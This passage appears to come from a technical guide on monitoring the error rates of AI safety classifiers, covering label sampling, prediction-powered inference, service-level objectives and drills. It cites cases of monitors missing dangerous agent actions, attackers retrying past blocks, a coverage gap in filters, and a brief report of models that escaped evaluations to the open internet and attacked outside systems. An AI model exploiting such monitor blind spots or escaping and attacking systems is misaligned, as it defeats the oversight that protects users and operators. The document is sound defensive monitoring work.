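Even a real change may be unrelated to harm. Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long texts with harmful passages reached the classifiers without the harmful part. The monitor still succeeded in 143 of the 160 runs with those texts, because the harmless text around the passages was different enough. An influx of nursing students could set off an alarm in the same way.

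Alarms based on statistics like the PSI can't distinguish a change in people from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier to the model, even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

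The distribution can shift without triggering an alarm if the measured change is too small. With two windows of 1,000, prevalence could rise from 0.2% to 6% before the true KS distance reached the alarm level. Smaller losses of recall are also hard to detect from the flag rate. In the worked example, even if traffic had no daily cycles, a test at three standard errors would need about 5.4 million conversations to detect the 5.3-point loss of recall that Piet and colleagues measured.

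If an operator reviews conversations only after an alarm, they get no labels that could show the monitor was wrong to stay silent. Sandoval and Topcu say this is why they can't confirm that the two campaigns that set off no alarm were harmless. Some failures would never set off an alarm on scores or embeddings, whatever the threshold. The ban on advice about electricity meters is one example, because it doesn't change the conversations, their embeddings or their scores.

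## Estimating error rates from a few labels

People can find some failures, such as the outdated rule on electricity meters, only by reading conversations and comparing the gate's decisions with the policy. In the worked example, reviewers can read at most a few thousand of the day's million conversations. A few hundred labels on flagged conversations give a good estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because almost everything the gate passes is harmless.

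### Why misses cost so much to find

Flagged conversations are already in a queue, and about one in four is harmful. If reviewers label a random 400 of the day's 6,790 flags, the 95% margin of error on precision is

1.96 × √(0.265 × 0.735 / 400) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

That is easily enough to notice a rise to 42%, the precision after harmful attempts double.

Recall also depends on the number of misses, and only one unflagged conversation in about 5,000 is harmful. A random sample of 3,000 contains no misses about 55% of the time. If reviewers find none, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

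(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

A miss rate of 0.1% across the 993,210 unflagged conversations would mean roughly 990 misses a day. With 1,800 true flags, recall could then be as low as 1,800 / 2,790, or 65%. The 3,000 clean labels are too few to tell whether the gate misses as many conversations as it did at launch or five times as many.

Larger random samples improve the estimate slowly. To estimate daily misses to within 50%, reviewers would have to find about 15 misses, which would take about 76,000 labels, or 1,270 hours at one minute each. A team that labels 3,000 conversations a day would finish in under a month, but the result would be a monthly average, and a sudden loss of recall in the last week would hardly change it.

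### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can get more out of 3,000 labels by reading a larger share of the conversations that the gate nearly flagged. Suppose that 150 of the 200 misses score between 0.50 and 0.80, 40 score between 0.20 and 0.50, and 10 score lower. The operator doesn't know these numbers but expects misses to be more common near the cutoff, and so samples each band at a different rate. A typical result looks like this:

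| Score band | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 600 | 9 | 16.7 | 150 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 90,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Below 0.20 | 893,210 | 1,500 | 0 | 595 | 0 |

The weight is the number of conversations in the band divided by the number labelled. If band b has N_b conversations, and reviewers label n_b of them at random and find h_b harmful, then

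estimated misses = Σ (N_b / n_b) × h_b

Leaving out the weights would be a serious mistake. Nine harmful conversations in 3,000 labels would suggest 2,980 misses a day instead of 150.

The true number is 200. The estimate is too low because the reviewers found no misses in the two lower bands, which happens about two times in three. One miss found in the middle band would have added 100 to the estimate, and one in the lowest band would have added 595. Over many days the estimates average 200, and a single day's estimate has a standard error of about 111. A simple random sample of the same size has a standard error of 257 and would need about 16,000 labels to reduce it to 111.

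To minimise the standard error, the operator assigns labels in proportion to N_b × √(p_b(1 − p_b)), where p_b is the share of the band expected to be harmful. That rule produced the split in the table. The lowest band is so large that it gets half of the labels, even though it holds only 5% of the misses.

Sampling by band improves the estimate but weakens the worst-case limit. Even if 1,500 labels in the lowest band reveal no misses, that band could still contain about 1,780 at 95% confidence. If a random sample reveals no misses, the limit for all passed traffic is 990. New kinds of attack may well score near zero, as the machine-generated ones in Piet and colleagues' test presumably did. An operator mainly worried about such attacks should move labels from the top band to the lowest one.

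### Flags, appeals and user reports

Companies already collect labels when they review flags, handle appeals and investigate complaints. These labels are free, but error rates estimated from them also depend on how people and systems selected the items.

Labels on flagged items alone can be used to estimate precision but not the miss rate. If the labels come from appeals, the precision estimate is also biased, because users with harmless requests have more reason to appeal. Suppose that 10% of the users behind false flags appeal and 1% of those behind true flags do. Reviewers then see 499 false flags and 18 true ones, and measure a precision of 3.5% when the actual precision is 26.5%.

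User reports are an even poorer guide to misses. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with fraud and gets it has no reason to complain. If outside reports reveal four of the day's 200 misses and the company then adds a more visible report button, the number reported might rise to eight with no change in the gate or the traffic.

Selection can also distort comparisons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

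These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the two modes across all sessions also requires knowing how often the pipeline flags each one. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.5% of auto-mode sessions, the overall rates of detected harm would be almost equal, at 0.063% and 0.060%. Both rates exclude harmful sessions that the pipeline missed.

Appeals and reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but to estimate error rates, the operator needs items chosen at random with known probabilities. A simple way to get them is to mix a small random sample of passed traffic into the ordinary review queue.

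### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, but its mistakes bias any rate calculated from its labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects this bias with a random sample that people label as well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a version that, for a simple share of harmful items, becomes

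estimate = η × (1/N) Σ ŷ_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − η × ŷ_i)

Here ŷ is the model's label and y is the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first sum covers N items that only the model has labelled, and the second covers n items that both have labelled. The constant η controls how much the estimate relies on the model. With η = 0, the estimate is the human average, and with η = 1, it is the model's average plus the mean human correction.

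Suppose a model labels the day's flags in the worked example and calls 35.3% of them harmful. Reviewers label a random 400. On those 400, the model marked 142 as harmful (35.5%) and the reviewers marked 106 (26.5%), so the correction is −9.0 points. The estimate of precision is

35.3% − 9.0% = 26.3%

If the model and the reviewers disagreed on 44 of the 400 flags, the margin of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. Without the model, reviewers would have to label about 760 flags to reach a 3.1-point margin. Setting η to 0.7 would cut the margin to 2.8 points.

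The estimate is unbiased even if the model is inaccurate, because the human-labeled sample measures the model's average error directly. An inaccurate model only makes the estimate noisier. But the sample must be drawn at random from the same traffic, so appeals can't be used, and the operator must choose η without looking at the current batch. Zhang, Cai and colleagues allow η to change over time if it depends only on earlier data.

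The method works much worse for misses. Suppose the model labels all 993,210 passed conversations. It finds 160 of the 200 misses and wrongly labels 1,000 harmless conversations as misses, a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The model is wrong about 1,040 conversations, about five times the number of actual misses. With 3,000 random human labels and η = 1, the standard error is about 590 misses a day, more than twice the 257 from using the human labels alone. The best η, about 0.14, lowers the standard error only to 243.

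A better use of the model's labels is to choose which conversations reviewers read. The model flags 1,160 passed conversations, and about one in seven is a real miss. If reviewers label 180 of those and 2,820 of the rest, and weight the results as before, the standard error falls to about 122. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 misses that neither the gate nor the model flagged.

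### Anthropic's self-assessment

Running a second large model over all traffic takes a lot of compute. Anthropic reduces this by having Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, while the server still holds the processed text in memory. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The software adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a verdict on possible harm, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model prompted for the task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of what the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority cases.

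The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not recall against the written policy. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those. Self-assessment's true recall could then be anywhere from 62%, if it flags none of the harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed, to 82%, if it flags all of them. Human labels on a random sample would narrow that range.

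A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for a gate. In the worked example, it would produce 9,980 false flags a day, twice as many as the existing gate does. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic found that blocking on these verdicts in real time would only have cut attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see what triggers a block and try again. The company instead runs self-assessment in the background, groups each day's flags by customer, and sends accounts with many high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping makes isolated false positives less of a problem. One investigation uncovered more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single customer.

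The same article reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. Higher recall improves detection but complicates monitoring, because each new Claude model can have different error rates. If an upgrade raised recall from 78% to 90%, the number of true flags would rise by 15% even if users attempted no more harm. An operator who uses these verdicts in prediction-powered inference should re-estimate the correction for every model version.

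Training may also cause agreement with the reference classifier to overstate Claude's accuracy. According to the article, Anthropic trained Claude on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier has the same blind spots as Claude Mythos Preview, any harm that they and Claude all overlook isn't counted as a miss.

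### Tracking the error rate over time

A single estimate of the error rate describes one period, so an operator monitoring a gate has to combine labels as they arrive, without raising a false alarm whenever a week has more errors than usual by chance. Unlike alarms on unlabelled data, tests that do this are not triggered by changes in traffic that don't affect the error rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, track the average of any loss that has a fixed range, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, and the alarm fires when

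L_t > U₀ + ε

U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate at launch, and L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate since then. L_t must hold at all steps simultaneously so that the operator can check it after each label. If the probability that U₀ is wrong is at most δ_S, and the probability that L_t is wrong at even one step is at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

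Suppose reviewers label 3,000 flags at launch and find that 73.5% are false. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

U₀ = 0.735 + √(ln(1 / 0.025) / (2 × 3,000)) ≈ 0.760

With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm fires once L_t exceeds 81.0%. The influx of nursing students raises the false share of flags to 79.3%. That is 5.8 points above the launch figure, slightly more than the tolerance, but below 81.0%, so the alarm would probably not fire. An update that moves every score up by half a standard deviation raises the false share to 90.8%. If the update happened on the first day, a few hundred labels should be enough to trigger the alarm.

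The later a change happens, the longer it takes to detect, because L_t applies to the average since launch. After 1,000 labels at the normal rate, reviewers would need about 760 more for the average to reach 81.0%, before allowing for the margin of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy of starting a new test at each step and responding to the first one that raises an alarm. Leong also tried this with betting tests.

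The test needs true labels on independent items, but the labels can arrive late or in batches. It makes no assumption about how the data change, so it covers covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on simulated data and on real datasets, including images of handwritten digits. They also confirmed that ordinary tests raise far more false alarms when the results are checked repeatedly.

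Their method is better suited to estimating precision than misses. With 3,000 labels, the Hoeffding margin is 2.5 percentage points, or about 24,600 conversations a day in passed traffic. Bounds that adapt to rare errors are much tighter, but even if the 3,000 labels include no misses, these bounds can't bring the upper limit below 990 misses a day. Overall accuracy would also be a poor choice of loss, because doubling the misses would raise the gate's total error rate only from 0.519% to 0.539%.

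Amoukou and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that needs no labels after launch. Zhang, Cai and colleagues write that it uses the deployed model to fill in the missing labels, that its false-alarm guarantee depends on assumptions about that model's calibration, and that it typically needs many samples. The calibration assumptions are hard to check on live traffic and doubtful for safety gates, since Liu and colleagues found most guard models overconfident. If a gate gives a new attack a score of 0.01, for example, the monitor would also count that attack as almost certainly harmless.

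Zhang, Cai and colleagues' own method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, falls between the two. At each step it takes a small batch with human labels and a larger batch with only model labels, and calculates the prediction-powered estimate from both. It then applies the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of limit on false alarms. Because it uses human labels, the method works without assumptions about the quality of the labelling model, but each step requires human labels for examples drawn at random from that period's traffic.

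They tested it on image classification, on a language model whose answers another language model judged, and on a telecommunications task. They report that it tracked errors more accurately and raised alarms sooner than methods that used only human labels or no human labels. These tests don't show how well it would work on a gate's misses, where the labelling model's false positives can outnumber the harmful items. In that case the false-alarm limit would still hold, but the alarm might take a very long time to fire.

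### Error rates for OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, with separate evaluations on stored data and on live traffic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main live result, OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the existing tool (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

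Reviewers can compare the recall of two versions of a gate with little labeling. They label a sample of what each version flags, and the ratio of true flags gives the ratio of recalls, so they don't have to search the passed images. This doesn't give the absolute recall, because the ratio would be 1 whether both versions caught 90% of abusive images or 50%.

Results from early customers measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a strict cutoff. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one category. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's ban rules.

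Precision depends on prevalence, so fal's figure doesn't apply to other services. The gate in the worked example would have a precision of 78.6% if prevalence were 2%.

Recall can also differ between groups within the same traffic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They caution that the gap matters in practice if the test set resembles real cases. If recall is 61% for one group and 87% for everyone else, overall recall falls from 84% to 79% when that group's share of abusive images rises from 10% to 30%, even if the classifier doesn't change. An operator who labels only enough items to estimate overall recall would see the decline but not its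 cause or the unequal protection.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports error rates on three datasets. In auto mode, a fast filter checks each risky action, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, reasoning before it decides.

| | False positives on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
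|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is also the least certain one. If it represents nine misses in 52, the exact 95% interval is about 8% to 30%. The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, about 4.3% to 7.3%, but its attempts are invented and appear to be easier to catch.

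The 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect. The true miss rate in use could be higher than 17%, and a larger set collected in the same way wouldn't correct that.

Later tests produced different rates. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands inserted into a study of paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

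*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an unsigned summary on besthub.dev, reports a much worse result. In a test with deliberately unclear permissions, 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) went through. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain actions without a check. Among the dangerous actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%. A language model supplied the labels, with human verification, and the summary deserves less weight than Anthropic's own data. Still, the spread from 5.7% to 81% shows that a miss rate means little without a description of how the testers collected the dangerous items.

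### When the labellers change

All these estimates depend on human labels being correct, but labellers make mistakes, and their standards can change. Mistakes matter most in the search for misses. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, an estimate from a random sample of passed traffic will include about 990 misses a day that don't exist, on top of the 200 real ones. A second reviewer should check every harmful label in that sample, which takes little time because there are only a few.

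Reviewers' attention can change within a session. In Anthropic's August study, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers were doing a coding task and didn't know which behaviour the study measured, so professional reviewers would probably do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and the decline may partly reflect who got through more prompts. The decline is still a good reason to limit the length of review sessions and shuffle the order of items.

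Slower changes come from new staff, new instructions and habit. The operator can detect them by giving current labellers some items that earlier ones have already labelled, mixed in with new work so that nobody knows which are which. Suppose reviewers marked 106 of 400 random flags as harmful in January, and the June team marks 134 of the same 400:

| | Harmful in June | Harmless in June |
|---|---|---|
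| Harmful in January | 100 | 6 |
| Harmless in January | 34 | 260 |

The share of harmful labels rose by 28 / 400, or 7 percentage points. Because both teams labelled the same items, only the 40 changed labels contribute to the uncertainty. The 95% margin is about 3 points, so the June team is stricter. If measured precision on new traffic also rose from 26.5% to 33.5% over those months, the change of labellers could account for the whole rise.

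The overlap doesn't show which team applied the policy correctly, so the people who wrote the policy should judge the 40 disputed items. When one team replaces another, both can label the same items for a week so the operator has a correction before the old team leaves. The same procedure works for a language model that labels traffic. The operator records the model's version and prompt, and runs the old and new versions on the same items before switching.

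Prediction-powered inference can't correct this kind of drift, because it adjusts the model's labels to match the human ones. Risk tracking has the same weakness. The June team's stricter labels would make the false share of flags appear to fall by 7 points, enough to hide the whole rise from 73.5% to 79.3% that the nursing students caused.

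## Writing service-level objectives for a gate

Alarms and labelled samples show how a gate is performing, but the operator still has to decide which results are acceptable and which should wake an engineer at night. Companies that run large online services make these decisions with service-level objectives. The method comes from site reliability engineering, a discipline Google started in the early 2000s. It works well for checking that a gate scores every conversation but less well for recall, and rare catastrophic misses need a separate rule.

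### Indicators, error budgets and burn rates

A service-level indicator measures how well a service is working. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's reliability workbook, recommends using the ratio of good events to all events as the indicator. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a stated period, and the error budget is the number of bad events the target allows.

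Suppose the operator in the worked example wants 99.9% of conversations to be validly scored over 30 days, meaning that the gate receives each one and returns a real score in time. The gate handles 30 million conversations in that period, so the error budget is 30,000 conversations without a valid score.

The burn rate is how fast the service spends the budget:

burn rate = actual share of bad events / share the objective allows

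At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of conversations go unscored. About 41,667 conversations arrive each hour, so 600 go unscored per hour. That uses 2% of the budget each hour, and the budget runs out in 50 hours. If the gate fails completely, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

To set an alert, the operator chooses what share of the budget a problem may use within a given window before the alert fires. The burn rate that triggers the alert is that share times the length of the period, divided by the length of the window. For 2% of the budget in one hour of a 720-hour period, the burn rate is 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. The table applies Google's suggested starting values to the worked example. A page is an immediate alert to the engineer on duty, and a ticket can wait for working hours.

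| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget spent | Unscored conversations | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | 600 | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | 1,500 | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | 3,000 | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | 3,000 | Ticket |

An alert fires only while the burn rate is above the limit in both windows. If the gate fails completely, the one-hour average passes 1.44% after 52 seconds. If engineers fix the gate ten minutes later, the one-hour average stays above the limit for almost another hour, but the five-minute average drops below it within five minutes, so the alert stops. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes commercial monitoring software that uses the same pairs of windows.

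Simpler rules work badly. Google calculates that an alert on any ten-minute period with more than 0.1% errors could fire 144 times a day on a service that still meets its objective. Requiring a failure to last ten minutes before the alert fires would miss a gate that repeatedly fails for five minutes and recovers, although each complete five-minute failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget.

Burn rates are also unreliable when traffic is low. If a product has ten conversations an hour, a single unscored conversation uses 13.9% of the product's monthly error budget and triggers a page. Google's suggestions include combining several small services, but it cautions that the combined figure can hide that one of them has failed completely.

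### Why coverage comes first

Coverage is the share of conversations that reach the gate. The gate's other measurements describe only those conversations. If 10% of the traffic in the worked example bypasses the gate and is as likely to be harmful as the rest, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. But recall on the anchor set stays at 90%, the false-positive rate among scored conversations stays at 0.5%, and a drift alarm on the scores has nothing unusual to detect.

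Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. It disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

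The cause was a configuration flag intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Constantin doesn't report how Anthropic discovered the gap.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company found no concerning misuse in the remaining 62. That is reassuring, but the review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

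Nobody noticed the gap, although Anthropic had a general plan to continually monitor whether its protections were sufficient, which it stated in a safeguards report the month the gap began. The gap was nine months old when Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, but the assessment didn't cover the contractor platform, according to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi agrees with the company that the main concern is the likelihood of other similar mistakes, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

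A coverage indicator would have exposed the gap only if its total included the contractors' conversations. The operator should take that total from the system that answers users, such as the assistant's request log or billing records, because the gate's own log omits conversations that never reach the gate. The operator should then match each conversation to a gate record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that a separate service record each request, including the configuration version, before releasing it, so that software can later look for requests with no matching result. It also advises keeping the logs running when someone turns off blocking.

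Each route into the model (a product, vendor platform or internal tool) needs its own coverage objective. In the worked example, a route with 500 conversations a day makes up 0.05% of traffic. If all of its conversations bypassed the gate for a month, they would use 15,000 of the 30,000 conversations in the error budget, and the overall objective would still be met.

Some monitors examine only a sample by design, so their coverage objective is the planned sampling rate. Anthropic's monitors for its own staff's use of Claude examine 25% of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools but only 0.2% of other requests in which a model uses tools. ai.rud.is points out that the cybersecurity incidents behind a higher risk rating in the August report all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions in that traffic and the monitor samples each one independently,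 the chance that it examines at least one is about 18%.

### Scores that aren't real

A conversation can reach the gate and still not get a valid score. Leong tested this with reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. Operators often limit how many tokens a gate may produce, because a score needs only a few. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit and left the reply empty.

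If the software fills in a default score for an empty reply, the log shows a number for every conversation and the gate appears to work. Suppose 1% of replies in the worked example are empty and the software records each as zero. The flag rate falls from 0.679% to 0.672%, a change too small to notice on a chart. But the burn rate for validly scored conversations is 10, so the six-hour alert would page someone after about 3.6 hours. To get that alert, the operator has to count invalid replies before the software replaces them. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure rather than as a safe result.

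Attacks may also be more likely than ordinary requests to produce invalid scores. o3 returned a valid score half the time at a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts, but needed 117 for harmful prompts with a machine-optimised suffix. Between those limits, most harmless prompts would get a valid score and most attacks wouldn't. Leong measured this on o3 only, and the difference could come from the length of the prompts or the strange suffixes rather than the harmful content.

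### Timeouts and what happens after them

A slow gate delays the answer, so the application stops waiting after a set time. It then either lets the conversation through unchecked (fails open) or refuses it (fails closed). tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's essay, argues that most teams don't know which their system does, because it depends on how someone wrote the error handling.

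Suppose every call in the worked example times out for ten minutes, during which 6,944 conversations arrive. A gate that fails open lets through about 14 harmful conversations, 12 or 13 of which it would normally catch. A gate that fails closed refuses about 6,930 harmless ones, more than the 4,990 it wrongly flags in a whole day.

tianpan.co suggests choosing separately for each product, according to the cost of a miss and of a refusal. A brainstorming tool might fail open, while an agent that can make payments might fail closed. A third option is to fall back on a smaller, faster classifier. The operator should count timeouts by outcome (passed, refused or checked by the fallback) and shouldn't count a fallback score as a normal one, since the fallback has its own error rates.

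Failing closed also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. In an experiment cited on tianpan.co, about 30 characters of adversarial text hidden in a shared prompt template made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of requests containing it. Those rejections were false positives rather than timeouts, so the gate would have returned valid scores throughout.

Load tests should include the gate, because companies often give it much less computing capacity than the main model and it can fail first when traffic rises. The gate's time limit has to fit the product's speed target. If users should see the first word within two seconds and the slowest 1% of checks take at least 0.4 seconds, the model has at most 1.6 seconds left in those cases. Running several checks at the same time cuts the delay from the sum of their times to the time of the slowest one.

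### A set of indicators

The targets in this table are illustrations for the worked example. An operator whose gate screens requests about weapons would choose stricter ones.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Match the assistant's log of conversations against the gate's records | With valid scores and timeouts, 99.9% validly scored over 30 days on every route |
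| Valid scores | Count replies that contain a number in the allowed range, before any default | Part of the 99.9% |
| Timeouts | Count calls over the time limit, by what happened next | Part of the 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | Label 400 random flags a day | At most 0.6% |
| Upper bound on misses | Label 3,000 random passed conversations a day | At most 400 a day, averaged over 30 days |
| Anchor-set recall | Rescore the anchor set every day and after every change | At least 88%, with a person reading every new miss |
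| Time to detect | From the first affected conversation to the first alert or report that someone acts on | One hour if a route loses all screening, one month if recall falls by 5 points |
| Time to repair | From detection until screening is normal and the gate has scored the conversations it skipped | One day |

An objective is useful only if the operator can collect enough data to test it. With 400 labelled flags, the estimated false-positive rate has a margin of 0.03 percentage points, so the operator can test a 0.6% target daily. The operator would learn much less from complaints, because blocked users usually rephrase, try again or leave, as tianpan.co notes.

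The objective for misses needs a longer period, because one day's 3,000 labels are too few to bring the upper bound below 990 misses a day. Over 30 days, reviewers label 90,000 passed conversations and expect to find about 18 misses. Finding 18 would put the 95% upper bound at about 295 misses a day, well within the target. If reviewers found 27 or more, the operator would fail to meet the target.

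Burn-rate alerts work for coverage, valid scores and timeouts, but not for recall. A 90% recall objective leaves an error budget of 10% of harmful items, so a burn rate of 14.4 would require the gate to miss 144% of harmful items. Google gives the same example for a service with a 90% availability target. A complete failure uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour, so an alert that requires 2% in an hour can never fire.

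Time to detect is easy to measure wrongly because teams usually identify the first affected conversation only afterwards. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to restricted models for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is. The repair took less than 0.5% of the total time, so the incident would have looked like a success if the objective had covered only repair time.

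Long delays also make the damage harder to assess. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during evaluations. In two of the cases, the models had attacked outside systems, including a real company's website.

### Monitoring drills

A drill sends known harmful test items through the live system and checks whether the gate catches them. The items should enter the same way ordinary user requests do, so that the drill also tests the configuration, the logs and the review queue, whereas rescoring the anchor set tests only the classifier.

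Suppose the operator draws 300 new items a week from a large pool on which the gate's recall is 90%. The expected number of catches is 270, and the standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.2

Three standard deviations below 270 is 254.4, so 254 or fewer catches should start an investigation. An unchanged gate would catch that few in about one week in 400. If recall fell to 80%, the drill would trigger an investigation in about 98% of weeks. A fall of 5.3 points, the loss Piet and colleagues measured in their ageing jailbreak detector, would trigger one in about half of all weeks, so the chance of detecting it within four weeks is roughly 95%. These detection rates apply only if the fall affects the kinds of item in the pool.

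The standard deviation comes from drawing different items each week. If the operator sends the same 300 items every week and the gate always gives the same text the same score, the number of catches should not change, so even one lost catch would be worth investigating.

The total number of items caught can hide a route that bypasses the gate. Suppose there are 30 routes with ten items on each. If one route loses all screening, the expected total falls only from 270 to 261, well above the alarm level. But all ten items on that route pass, which would happen only about once in ten billion drills with a working gate at 90% recall. A weekly drill through Anthropic's contractor platform would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap in its first week.

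*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also recommends regular tests with known violations, and advises treating the defence as compromised if any gets through. In the worked example, this rule would raise an alarm every week, since a normal drill has about 30 misses. The rule works for a second, smaller group of items that the gate has always scored near 1. These items show whether the gate is running, while the harder ones measure recall.

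The drill has to follow each item to a human reviewer. Anthropic's monitors for internal use have a second stage that filters out false positives. thezvi reports that this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. An operator who tested only the first stage would greatly overestimate how many real problems reach reviewers.

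The team running the drill should keep its own list of what it sent, because if a failure turns off logging, the gate will have no record of the test. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise test items, but the software must be able to exclude them from all the ordinary statistics. Google cautions that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones. The test texts should contain no usable instructions, in case the gate lets them through and the model answers.

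### Objections to error budgets

An error budget for a safety gate can seem to permit harm. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, a guide by the music service's engineers, says that some errors are acceptable as long as the service stays within its objective. That is reasonable when the error is a song that fails to load, but much less so when a gate lets through a request for help with a weapon.

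In the worked example, if the failures were random, the 30,000 unscored conversations would include about 60 harmful ones. The gate would have caught 54 of these, so the failures would add 54 to the roughly 6,000 harmful conversations it already misses in a normal month. The budget therefore adds little harm on average, and a stricter target would do less good than a small improvement in recall.

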